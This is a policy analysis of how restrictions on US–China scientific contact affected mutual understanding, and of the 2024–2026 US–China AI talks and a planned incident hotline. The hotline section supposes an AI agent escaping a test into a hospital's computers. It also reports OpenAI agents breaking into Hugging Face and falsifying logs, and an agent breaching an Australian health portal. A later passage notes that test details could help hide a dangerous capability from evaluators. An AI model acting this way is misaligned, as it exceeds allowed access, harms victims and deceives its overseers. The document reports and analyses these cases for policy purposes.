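Americans could still learn about Soviet computing, because CoCom restricted goods but not most conversation. In 1959 eight American computer specialists toured Soviet laboratories and published a detailed report. From the late 1960s the RAND Corporation, a research institute, published a newsletter on Soviet computing. The decision to copy IBM made Soviet machines easier to understand, since American engineers already knew the design. American engineers also knew about the copying, and in the 1980s some at DEC, an American computer maker,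 etched a joke in clumsy Russian about stealing into one of their chips for whoever took it apart.

American officials had underestimated how extensive and well organized Soviet technology theft was. The evidence came from about 4,000 documents that Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer, gave French intelligence in 1981 and 1982. More visits to Soviet laboratories would probably not have revealed it, so CoCom is a poor test of what happens when scientists lose contact. A better test would compare American estimates of Soviet computing before and after 1980, when the United States cut back scientific exchanges over the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

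### NASA and the Wolf Amendment

In 2011 Congress restricted contact with China through a clause in that year's budget law, and it has kept the clause in force. Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican who chaired the House subcommittee that funds NASA, added the clause. As quoted in Roll Call, a Washington newspaper, it bars NASA and the White House science office from spending money to work "bilaterally in any way" with China or Chinese-owned companies. NASA also can't host official Chinese visitors. According to UC Merced's *National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA)*, the ban also covers scientists who receive NASA grants. NASA can make an exception if it consults the FBI and then certifies to Congress in advance that the activity won't give away sensitive technology.

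The word "bilaterally" still allows conferences and projects that involve several countries. NASA's own staff overlooked this in 2013. That March, federal agents arrested a Chinese contractor who was leaving the country with a computer, which turned out to hold nothing sensitive. NASA's administrator, Charles Bolden, then stopped issuing new credentials to citizens of China and some other countries while the agency reviewed its background checks. The organizers of a conference on the Kepler space telescope, planned for November at NASA's Ames center, wrongly thought this freeze still applied and told six Chinese scientists not to come, according to Physics Today's *Ban on US-China space program ties means missed opportunities for NASA*.

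Ames gave a different reason in an email, claiming that federal law barred it from hosting any Chinese citizen at a conference (SpacePolicyOnline, *Wolf Disputes Effect of Law on Chinese Participation in Kepler Conference*). The conference's scientific committee accepted this claim and called the consequences of the law "deplorable" (SpaceRef, *Second Kepler Science Conference Statement from the Science Organizing Committee*). Some prominent American astronomers announced a boycott.

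Wolf himself corrected them on October 8. He wrote that the clause mainly restricted bilateral dealings and didn't apply to individual Chinese citizens unless they represented their government. In his reply, which SpacePolicyOnline published as *Text of Bolden Response to Wolf Letter Re Chinese Participation* (2013), Bolden blamed mid-level managers at Ames. NASA invited the six scientists again after a government shutdown ended later that month. NASA managers had misread a short American law about their own agency, so an astronomer in Beijing was even less likely to read it correctly. But the managers' error was about a rule, and it doesn't show that Americans had begun to misjudge China's space program.

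China had planned its own space station since 1992, so the law did not create that program. China launched a small test laboratory in September 2011, months after the amendment passed, finished a permanent station in 2022, and brought back samples from the far side of the Moon in 2024. The law did not end a close partnership either. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Wolf Shirks Responsibility for Effects of China Ban* points out that NASA scientists had shied away from Chinese contacts even before it passed.

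The Wolf Amendment lets NASA work with China's space agency only after a certification to Congress. NASA used this exception in 2023, for example, to let scientists with NASA grants apply to study Moon rocks that a Chinese probe had collected. Payload's *A Debate on the Wolf Amendment* therefore goes too far in concluding that the law has completely stalled talks on cooperation between the two agencies. Still, the certification requirement means that Americans will start very few joint projects.

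### Warnings about satellite collisions

In 2021 China's new space station, with astronauts aboard, moved twice to avoid Starlink internet satellites operated by the American company SpaceX. The Space Review's *The Starlink-China Space Station near-collision* (2022) describes what each government told the United Nations afterwards. China complained in December that it couldn't tell where one of the satellites was going because the satellite had been changing its orbit continuously. The United States replied in January that its Space Command had seen no significant chance of a collision and so had sent no emergency warning.

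Both governments could have been honest about the risk. If an object's position is uncertain by about the same amount in every direction, the chance that it hits another is roughly:

P = (r² / 2σ²) × e^(−d² / 2σ²)

Here d is the expected distance between them, r is how close their centers must come for a collision, and σ is the standard deviation of the error in the predicted positions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that d is 1 kilometer and r is 20 meters. An operator who knows the satellite's plans and can predict the positions to within about 100 meters would calculate practically no risk. One who can predict them only to within about a kilometer would calculate a risk of about 1 in 8,000. NASA normally moves the International Space Station when the risk exceeds 1 in 10,000, so the Chinese would be right to move their station even though the Americans would be right to see no emergency.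 Both estimates would be well calibrated, but a message sharing the satellite's plans could have made the astronauts' maneuver unnecessary.

Their accounts of the contact are harder to reconcile. China's Foreign Ministry said that officials had emailed the American side several times and received no reply, while the US government said it knew of no such attempt. The emails may have gone unread, or either government may have made a false statement. Jonathan McDowell, an astronomer who tracks satellites, used public data to confirm that the close passes had happened. Bill Gerstenmaier, a SpaceX vice president, said that the company gave the State Department information about close approaches, "but I don't know what happens after".

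The Wolf Amendment can't be the whole explanation. It binds NASA but not Space Command, the State Department or SpaceX, and even NASA had exchanged orbital data with China's space agency earlier in 2021 to keep their Mars probes from colliding. In February 2022 China began publishing its space station's orbit every day.

In October 2025, Alvin Drew, NASA's director for space sustainability, told a conference in Sydney that for years NASA had warned the Chinese of possible collisions and offered to move its own satellite. According to Space.com's *China reached out to NASA to avoid a potential satellite collision*, the Chinese agency had now contacted NASA first. The Space Review quotes Drew as saying this had never happened before. Drew was speaking about NASA, so his remark doesn't settle whether Chinese officials emailed other American agencies in 2021. The contact does show that a narrow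 safety channel can improve while a general ban on cooperation stays in force, though here the improvement took 14 years.

### Scientists under the China Initiative

The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from November 2018 to February 2022, provides better statistical evidence because it put some scientists under much more pressure than others. Its stated aim was to stop economic espionage, but many cases concerned academics who had not disclosed Chinese posts or income on grant forms. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin et al., 2022) counts about 150 academics whom the government openly investigated and two dozen whom it charged. Prosecutors dropped the best-known case, against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a year after his arrest. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, had begun its own investigations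 of undisclosed foreign support in August 2018.

In *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (2024), Jia, Roberts and colleagues compared 35,140 American life scientists who had written papers with Chinese partners in 2010–14 with 78,086 who had written only with partners from other foreign countries. Citations fell in both groups, because newer papers have had less time to attract them. In the group without Chinese partners, the yearly average fell from 114 in 2015–18 to 47.9 in 2019–21, or 42 percent of its earlier level. In the group with Chinese partners, it fell from 383.8 to 147.4, or 38 percent. The scientists with Chinese partners therefore received about 9 percent fewer citations than they would have if their average had fallen at the same rate as the other group's.

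This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. They had done so before 2019, which supports the comparison. After adjusting for ethnicity and earlier productivity, Jia and colleagues estimated the loss of citations at 10.5 percent. The number of biomedical papers fell by only 2.1 percent. Fewer citations need not mean worse science, since an American scientist who stops working with a colleague in Shanghai may also lose readers there.

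Jia and colleagues also interviewed 12 scientists, most of whom had worked or planned to work with Chinese partners. The scientists were reluctant to start or continue such projects, even when the rules allowed it, because a mistake on a form could lead to an investigation. Some had depended on Chinese laboratories for equipment or for recruiting students. American scientists would also learn through these relationships how Chinese laboratories work in practice.

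The effects reached beyond medicine. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, matched 6,926 American scientists and engineers who had Chinese partners with 13,685 who had other foreign partners. After 2018, those with Chinese partners received 17.5 percent less federal funding per year than the others and moved further from their earlier research topics. By the end of 2021, 8 percent of them had stopped publishing, compared with 5 percent of the others. Changing topics reduced the loss of funding for some, but not for scientists of Asian descent or those in sensitive fields. Scientists who change topics may also lose touch with Chinese researchers working on the old ones.

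Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 academics of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Seventy-two percent did not feel safe as researchers, 65 percent worried about working with China and 61 percent had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 percent wanted to avoid applying for more. The respondents were volunteers, not a random sample, and Xie and colleagues warn that frightened people may have been more likely to answer. Far more researchers think about leaving than leave. By 2018, before the China Initiative could have had much effect, the number of experienced scientists returning to China each year had already reached three to four times its 2005–10 level. It then grew faster in most fields.

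Song-Chun Zhu, for example, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, returned to China and became dean of Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. A move like this gives Chinese researchers a colleague who knows American laboratories well. American researchers lose a colleague who could have explained Chinese research to them, but they have a contact in Beijing if they stay in touch.

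### Who stopped reading whom

*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to measuring what each side knew about the other. It compares the shares of references to American and British work in about 2.1 million papers by teams in China from 2011 to 2019. The British share serves as a baseline because Chinese scientists were citing more Chinese research anyway as it improved. From 2016 the American share fell by 1.4 percentage points relative to the British share, or about 6.5 percent of its usual level. For American papers less than five years old, the fall was about 10 percent.

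Flynn and colleagues take this as a sign that less knowledge was reaching China. If Chinese scientists had merely become less willing to cite Americans, they argue, citations of old and new papers would have fallen equally. That isn't certain, because an author who wants to look patriotic can more easily leave out last year's American paper than a classic that everyone expects to see cited.

American citations of Chinese work did not change on average, but there were few to begin with. Chinese work made up 1.7 percent of the references in American and British papers, while American work made up about a fifth of those in Chinese papers. Scientists of Chinese ethnicity in the United States, who were best placed to follow Chinese science, did cite it less.

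Many of these changes began in 2016, two years before the China Initiative. They also affected people whom investigators were unlikely to target, such as ethnically Chinese scientists from third countries. Flynn and colleagues conclude that a hostile atmosphere caused much of the damage without any formal rule. Ethnically Chinese students reacted to it too, becoming 15 percent less likely to enter American doctoral programs, and many chose other English-speaking countries. If Flynn and colleagues are right about the atmosphere, repealing a restriction may not restore contact quickly.

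### Politics or the pandemic

Joint papers by American and Chinese scientists in all fields fell after 2019, just as COVID-19 closed borders. Wagner and Cai (2022), in *Changes in co-publication patterns among China, the European Union*, tried to separate the pandemic's effect from other causes by comparing the United States with Europe, where the pandemic also stopped travel. Between 2016 and 2021, the share of Chinese papers with American co-authors fell from 12 to 8 percent, while the share with European co-authors didn't fall, as it would have if the pandemic were the only cause.

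The timing of the decline is less clear. Wagner and Cai date it to 2019, but the two countries' share of the world's international papers rose until that year and fell only in 2020 and 2021. *A half-century of global collaboration in science and the 'Shrinking World'* (Okamura, 2022) likewise found the two countries moving apart after 2019. But papers take a year or more to write and publish, so many that appeared in 2020 came from projects that began before the pandemic. Flynn and colleagues' data end in 2019, and the decline that Jia and colleagues found began that year, so the pandemic can't explain those results.

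Politics therefore probably started the decline, and the pandemic made it worse. The two causes overlapped, since American visas for Chinese students fell to about a tenth of their earlier number. The decline wasn't uniform, as the number of joint AI papers was still growing slightly in 2021.

### The case for cutting ties

A government may accept a loss of contact if that keeps valuable technology from a rival, and there is some evidence that cutting ties can do this. The Soviet Union's large program of technology theft suggests that it could not easily make what it stole. The most famous breach of CoCom's rules came in the early 1980s, when a Japanese and a Norwegian company secretly supplied the Soviet Union with precision equipment for shaping submarine propellers. American officials blamed the sale for quieter Soviet submarines, although the submarines had begun to get quieter before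 it.

Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Isolation?*, found that the restrictions of 2018 hurt Chinese research. They compared Chinese scientists who had worked with Americans to those who had worked with Europeans. The first group's citations fell by 6 percent and its papers in leading journals by about 9 percent, and its members did not find equally good partners elsewhere. They estimate that Chinese researchers would have published 72,000 papers in leading journals in 2021, instead of 60,000, if the collaborations had continued. Flynn and colleagues found no such loss, but they studied Chinese scientists who cited a lot of American work, whether or not they had American partners, and their data end two years earlier.

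That is a success for someone who sees all Chinese scientific progress as a threat, but much less clearly a success for security, because the research was published openly and the loss per scientist was about the same as the one Jia and colleagues found in the United States. *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, from the Australian think tank ASPI, credits restrictions with reducing joint work on critical technologies since 2019, but less joint work doesn't show that fewer secrets leaked.

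The evidence on espionage is also mixed. The Justice Department has said that about 80 percent of its economic espionage prosecutions allege conduct that would benefit the Chinese state. This supports the department's view that China is the main culprit, though the figure partly reflects where investigators looked. In the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *April 3 2025 Hearing Transcript* (2025), a speaker listed cyber theft, forced technology transfer and academic espionage among the methods behind China's rise in space. Most of that rise happened while the Wolf Amendment was in force, so either the ban did little to prevent theft or China would have advanced even faster without it.

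The China Initiative uncovered little espionage at universities. Aghion and colleagues point out that only a small share of its cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Thorp (2022), the editor of *Science*, found very little evidence that trade secrets had reached China in the editorial *The China Initiative must end*. The Initiative may have deterred some theft, as supporters could argue, but this effect can't be measured, and the Initiative also frightened thousands of people who had stolen nothing.

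In the debate that Payload describes, Dean Cheng of the Potomac Institute, a think tank, argues more directly that China's military is closely involved in its space program, including work at leading universities, and that American visitors would risk having their devices hacked. His argument doesn't depend on the number of spies, and it also applies to AI laboratories with military ties. Dan Hart of the Atlantic Council replies that export controls already protect the technology, while the ban prevents small joint projects that could lead to wider talks. Hart has a point about open science, but export controls wouldn't stop someone from copying the data on a visitor's laptop.

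### Which cases measured misperception

None of these studies measured misperception directly by comparing people's beliefs about the other side before and after a cut-off. Flynn and colleagues measured reading, which is only indirect evidence of belief. The Kepler and Starlink disputes are documented failures of communication, but two incidents can't show that errors became more common. The other studies of the China Initiative measured output, money and fear, so they only suggest that each country's scientists now understand the other's less well. Archives could show whether misperception grew under CoCom, but the embargo cut trade far more than contact.

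AI also differs from each case. CoCom withheld machines that took years to copy, but anyone can download an open AI model in an afternoon, so the comparison fits chips much better than models. In the Starlink dispute, astronomers could check the claims against public orbital data, whereas a Chinese official who heard that an American AI agent had escaped might have nothing to check the warning against.

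The China Initiative and the NIH investigations put pressure on scientists largely through federal grants, which matter far less to an engineer at OpenAI or a researcher at a privately funded nonprofit than to a university researcher. Fear of suspicion could still affect Chinese-born staff at American AI companies, who are often the only people in a discussion able to read a Chinese safety report in the original or call a former classmate to ask what it means.

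## Official and unofficial talks: what they have achieved and what they may give away

American and Chinese officials can ask each other questions directly instead of relying on what a scientist hears from a former classmate. They held formal talks on AI in 2024 and again in 2026, and their governments have agreed to set up a channel for warnings about AI incidents. Neither government has said publicly which incidents it would cover or who would receive the warnings.

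### From Geneva to Washington

The first official meeting, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. MacCarthy and Schonander blame a mismatch between the delegations. The United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, to discuss military uses of AI. China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation turned to politics and trade. Afterwards the Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had protested against American restrictions. They issued no joint statement.

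In November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was already American policy. The Pentagon had put it in writing in 2022, and in May 2024 a State Department official had publicly invited China and Russia to say the same. MacCarthy and Schonander therefore think the two governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. Americans learned what China was willing to say in public but got no way to check what China does.

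Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to open a new dialogue on AI, but their governments described it differently from the start. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors". The Chinese spokesperson quoted in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) said the two countries should promote AI's development and improve its governance, and didn't mention terrorists or criminals. Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, found the same pattern in accounts of the whole summit, with both governments claiming to have achieved stability but meaning different things by it.

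Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who runs Chinese economic policy, discussed AI in New York in September. On September 20 Bessent announced that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Khaama Press' *US Proposes AI Security Hotline With China Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit* noted that the Chinese state news agency's account mentioned AI but no agreement on notification. Six days later, after Xi's state visit to Washington, Xinhua's *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirmed both the dialogue and a communication channel for incidents. It would therefore have been a mistake to read the first Chinese account as a refusal.

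According to Yeni Şafak's *US and China reach $30B tariff consensus*, the White House said in its own list of results that the two countries had agreed to call the relevant technologies "super intelligence" and had named the talks the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue. Xinhua called the talks a dialogue on artificial intelligence.

Trade negotiators now run the talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's Commerce Ministry as saying that the New York session took place under the two countries' mechanism for economic and trade consultations. One practical reason, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, is that the trade teams already meet often and have a stable channel. According to the same analysis, AI talks run this way will probably lean toward trade-related issues such as export controls. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative,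 said in September that chip controls were not part of the AI discussions. But the negotiators spend most of their time on tariffs and rare earths, and neither government has said how many AI specialists it brings. The Geneva problem could easily recur, with economists in place of diplomats.

### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. In a speech nine days earlier, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent had said that the two governments would share methods for testing models and create a direct channel for alerts. He said one reason to work together was to avoid misunderstandings.

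The result Bessent described afterwards concerned military AI instead. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes his November 20 interview with CNBC. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" (SI is his term for AI). He also said AI should not act on its own in "major military actions".

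These are different rules. Some warships carry guns that can fire automatically at an incoming missile, because a human would react too slowly. If the first rule covers such guns, it would forbid firing them automatically. The second would probably allow it, since shooting down one missile is hardly a major military action. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, raises the related question of whether a commander's approval of a whole operation would be enough, or whether someone would have to confirm each strike.

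The Chinese account is vaguer. According to Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". Centrum.cz found no mention of limits on military systems in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account either. Voice of America, a US-funded broadcaster, reports in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement.

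Xi may have agreed to what Bessent described, and Chinese officials may have chosen not to publish it. Bessent may instead have described a general remark about human control as a firmer promise about weapons. Or the two presidents may have had different ideas of what they had agreed. Outsiders can't tell which happened. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons is much better evidence of an agreement because both governments published it in nearly the same words.

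If the Chinese military later tests a drone swarm that picks its own targets, Americans who believe Bessent's account may accuse China of breaking a promise that Chinese officials don't think they made. In the survey experiments on trade, broken promises reduced support for cooperation more than kept promises increased it.

It isn't clear whether the AI dialogue has met since September. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, reported that the two sides had confirmed the next session for November 27. As of December 5, neither government appears to have announced that it took place. Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026) reports that a working group on agriculture, part of the same trade channel, met on November 23 and 24 and that the Chinese Commerce Ministry announced it the next day. The officials may have postponed the AI session or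 held it quietly. They could also be saving an announcement for Trump and Xi's next meeting, due in December.

### How a warning would travel

Suppose an AI agent built by an American company escapes during a test and gets into a Chinese hospital's computers. A working notification system would have to do the following.

1. **The company notices.** This may take time. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.
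2. **The company tells its own government.** Paul Triolo, the consultant, told VOA that each country would first need a domestic system that requires major AI companies to report serious incidents.
3. **Officials decide whether the incident is serious enough to report abroad.** The two governments would have to agree on the threshold in advance.
4. **Technical staff send the warning.** To be useful, it would have to identify the affected systems, say whether the agent is still active and explain how to block it.
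5. **The other government checks the warning, alerts the hospital and replies.**
6. **Both governments review what happened** and correct anything that slowed them down.

The United States is weak at the second step. California's law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger, but the report goes to the state government, not the federal government. Since November 2025, China has required operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cybersecurity incidents within an hour. Those rules would help a Chinese hospital report a break-in, but they were not designed for a laboratory whose agent has broken into a system abroad.

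An OpenAI agent breached an Australian health data portal in June 2026, but the Australian government, a US ally, did not hear about it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). If China had been the victim, a hotline between Washington and Beijing would have been useless for most of that time unless American officials knew about the breach.

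The threshold is undecided, and the experts VOA interviewed suggested different ones. Triolo thinks the likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face break-in would clearly meet Triolo's threshold but might not meet Chan's.

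Low and high thresholds for issuing warnings both have drawbacks. Suppose that one government learns of 500 AI incidents a year and that its rival could mistake five of them for an attack. A low threshold might produce 100 warnings that include all five, but the people receiving them would soon get used to ignoring them. A high threshold might produce only ten warnings but miss two of the five. The governments could use both thresholds, with a weekly list for minor break-ins and a telephone call for the rest. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, would add a higher level, at which an incident that involves nuclear command systems quickly reaches the two leaders.

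Staffing is also undecided. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that officials haven't said publicly who would run the channel or what would follow an alert. According to the Greek technology magazine InfoCom, the September announcement also didn't specify what information each side would share or when the channel would start working. Triolo suggests that existing AI safety institutions could house the staff. In the United States that would presumably be CAISI, but China has no exact equivalent.

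A warning is also only as good as the receiver's reason to believe it, since an attacker could claim that its attack was an accident. Timing helps here. Imagine that Chinese officials would normally think an intrusion like the one at the hospital 30 percent likely to be deliberate. After an accident, the American side manages to send a warning before the Chinese notice anything half the time. An attacker, who would lose the advantage of surprise, does so only 5 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, an early warning cuts the suspicion of an attack from 30 percent to about 4 percent:

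P(deliberate | early warning) = (0.05 × 0.3) / (0.05 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 0.04

If no early warning comes, the suspicion rises to about 45 percent. Silence is more suspicious when a channel exists than when there is none. A channel could therefore make some accidents more dangerous if domestic reporting is poor, because American officials can't warn anyone about an incident the company hasn't reported to them.

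### The maritime agreement as a model

*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, which Godek and Elmgren wrote for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, is the most detailed public plan for filling these gaps. It proposes a standing body that would develop shared definitions of AI risks and incidents, exchange information routinely, set notification procedures and review past incidents. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups that include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry. Existing defense channels would handle military AI in the physical world.

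Godek and Elmgren argue that meetings between the two militaries survive when they are regular, narrow in scope and seen as useful by both sides. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which the US and Chinese defense ministries signed in January 1998. Under it, officers meet regularly to discuss safety at sea and in the air. The agreement's record supports part of their argument, but it also shows that such meetings do little once a crisis has begun.

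The first serious test came on April 1, 2001, when a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 American crew members for 11 days. Joseph Prueher, the American ambassador, was a retired admiral who had commanded US forces in the Pacific and knew senior Chinese officers personally, but he couldn't get them to take his calls in the first hours. Diplomats ended the standoff with a carefully worded letter of regret. That September, American and Chinese officers met in Guam under the maritime agreement to discuss how to avoid another collision.

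Hotlines have had similar trouble. The two defense ministries agreed in 2008 to set up a direct telephone link, but the Chinese side declined to use it during the balloon incident of 2023. Kurt Campbell, then the White House's coordinator for Asia, complained in 2021 that a hotline had rung for hours in an empty room. Analysts often attribute this to the Chinese system, in which officers may not speak for their country until the Party's leaders have decided what to say. If so, better equipment won't help, and an AI hotline to a political office might also go unanswered. Technical staff might be able to answer sooner if they had standing permission to exchange facts but not to discuss blame.

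Supporters of contact hope that a working channel will let officials directly address false beliefs about their intentions, and this has happened at least once. In late October 2020, American intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders feared an American attack. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, to say that none was coming, and called again in January 2021. Milley told the Senate that he had made the calls to correct this fear. It's impossible to know what China would have done without them.

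China has also used the meetings as leverage. In August 2022 it canceled talks under the maritime agreement, along with other military contacts, to protest House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. Those talks did not resume until April 2024. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of its aircraft in the two years to fall 2023, more than in the whole previous decade. That period began almost a year before the cancellation, so the missing meetings can't have caused the whole increase. American officials reported fewer dangerous intercepts after Biden and Xi met in November 2023, months before the maritime talks resumed, which suggests that leaders' orders mattered more than the officers' talks.

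The US and Chinese militaries are holding talks again. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that the maritime working group met in Shanghai from November 18 to 20, and that a group on crisis communications met in Washington earlier that month. Work on a memorandum on preventing accidents has been slow, partly because officials within the US administration disagree about it.

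Talks on cybercrime are a closer precedent for AI, and a less encouraging one. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed to set up a cybercrime hotline and regular meetings between ministers. The meetings lapsed after 2017, as relations worsened. An AI channel that depends on a good relationship between the two presidents could lapse too.

### What the unofficial talks have produced

Scientists and former officials have met much more often than governments have. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together prominent researchers, mainly from China and the West. Yoshua Bengio helped to start them in 2023 with Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on a set of "red lines", under which no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek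 power, help to build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own or deceive its makers. At a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, they called on governments to establish verifiable red lines and to require developers to show that their systems are safe.

The Brookings–Tsinghua talks are smaller and focus more on war. Their participants include former officials and military scholars, and their most concrete products are the glossaries.

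The Singapore Consensus has the broadest backing from researchers, partly because it requires no commitments. More than 100 people met in Singapore in April 2025, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and scholars from Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They listed three research priorities: measuring a system's risks, building systems that behave as intended, and keeping control of systems after release. They also argued that competitors can share some of this work, as rival aircraft makers share safety information. Another edition followed in 2026.

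All these texts show that American and Chinese scientists can agree on wording, but they are much weaker evidence that anyone changed their mind. The organizers mostly invite people who already worry about AI, and Bengio and Yao would probably have signed a warning about self-copying machines before they met. Nobody appears to have asked participants before and after a meeting what they believed about the other country.

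The evidence that the talks have affected policy is suggestive at best. The chief executive of Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, signed the Beijing statement, and two months later his company became the first Chinese developer to join the Seoul safety commitments. Shanghai AI Laboratory later adopted red lines that cover several of the same dangers as the statement, but American companies had published similar lists by then, so the laboratory could have taken the idea from them. Yao and Xue Lan have both taken part in the dialogues and are associated with China's AI safety association, so they have a way to pass what they learn abroad to officials in Beijing. To show that this has happened, someone would have to trace an idea from a meeting into a government document, as Evangelista did for the Cold War.

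The Brookings–Tsinghua group had been discussing AI and international security for five years when Biden and Xi made their statement on nuclear weapons. The United States had already adopted the policy in that statement, so the talks could have mattered only by helping to persuade China. The alarm over Mythos is a simpler explanation for the new official dialogue than years of unofficial talks.

### What safety cooperation could give away

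Critics of these talks fear that a rival will learn secrets or gain abilities from them. Bucknall and colleagues examine how far this risk depends on the subject, and consider four dangers of joint work. It might advance dangerous abilities everywhere, help the rival more than one's own side, expose sensitive information, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a flaw in shared software.

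The first danger is real because safety research often makes AI more useful. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgments of its answers, partly to make AI do what people want. It later helped make ChatGPT a commercial success.

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification methods and shared protocols to be the safest subjects for cooperation. Verification means checking a claim about an AI system without trusting whoever made the claim. For example, a device in a data center might confirm that its chips are not training a giant model, without revealing what they are doing instead. Such a device would do little to make anyone's models more capable, and both countries would have to trust it, so they have a reason to design it together. One risk is that engineers who know how the device detects cheating may also know how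 to fool it. Protocols are agreed procedures, such as the steps a developer should take after finding that a model can help to make a pathogen. The governments can compare these procedures without discussing the pathogen.

Bucknall and colleagues are more wary of evaluations, and of shared infrastructure that one side could sabotage. A good test can be dangerous to share if, for example, it includes prompts for cyberattacks. This is awkward for the official dialogue, because Bessent promised an exchange on testing, the subject that MacCarthy and Schonander emphasize most.

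The officials could reduce the risk by sharing their testing methods but not their test questions. For instance, a method for telling whether a model has noticed that it is being tested would help evaluators in both countries without giving anyone instructions for causing harm. Some methods can still be risky to share. Knowing how many attempts American testers give a model before they declare it safe could help someone who wants to hide a dangerous ability from them.

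Another objection is that China could use talks to delay American action or to look responsible while changing nothing. China suspended talks on nuclear arms control in July 2024, after a single round, to protest against American arms sales to Taiwan, so Americans have reason to expect it to use AI talks as leverage. Delay does serious harm if the United States holds back a policy while it waits for an agreement, but little if the two sides only exchange information. So far the talks have not slowed American restrictions. The Commerce Department tightened its limits on remote access to chips three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

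Both governments also benefit from publicity about the talks. Chinese officials can use the talks to portray their country as an equal AI power. Bessent presented the military understanding as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip, although nobody has published its terms.

Many Chinese commentators have the opposite fear, that the talks are a way to hold China back. Asia Times reported before the September summit that state media and commentators thought the Trump administration wanted AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. They also expected more American controls, which followed. On December 1, the Commerce Ministry accused Washington of using its new rules on chips and remote computing to suppress Chinese AI, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'*. The ministry also complained about Treasury sanctions on Chinese AI startups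 over alleged theft of trade secrets.

The Treasury's role in the AI dialogue makes American reassurances harder to believe. Bessent leads the American side, and his department is also responsible for the sanctions and the proposed investment ban. In the CNBC interview where he praised the military understanding, he also said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead and that the government was cutting off remote access to chips. A Chinese official could conclude, without misunderstanding anything, that the United States wants China to be safe but also to stay behind.

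To address this suspicion, MacCarthy and Schonander would leave export controls out of the talks. They also would not press China to stop releasing open models, because Beijing would see that as another form of containment. Leaving out export controls avoids one quarrel during the talks, but Chinese officials will still have the controls in mind.

### Exchanging information or negotiating limits

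MacCarthy and Schonander want what Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls "parallel" action, in which each country learns what the other does about a danger and then takes the precautions it thinks wise, without bargaining. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, wants agreements that would probably constrain China's development of AI and place modest limits on American capabilities. Triolo, whose position lies between these, wants the governments to define red lines on matters such as cyberattacks, biosecurity and model theft.

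In a November 2026 article for the Chinese magazine Caixin, Gilad Abiri argues that the next subject worth discussing is what developers must do before they release a system. The two governments could compare their requirements without negotiating, or agree on a common minimum, so the agenda could suit either camp.

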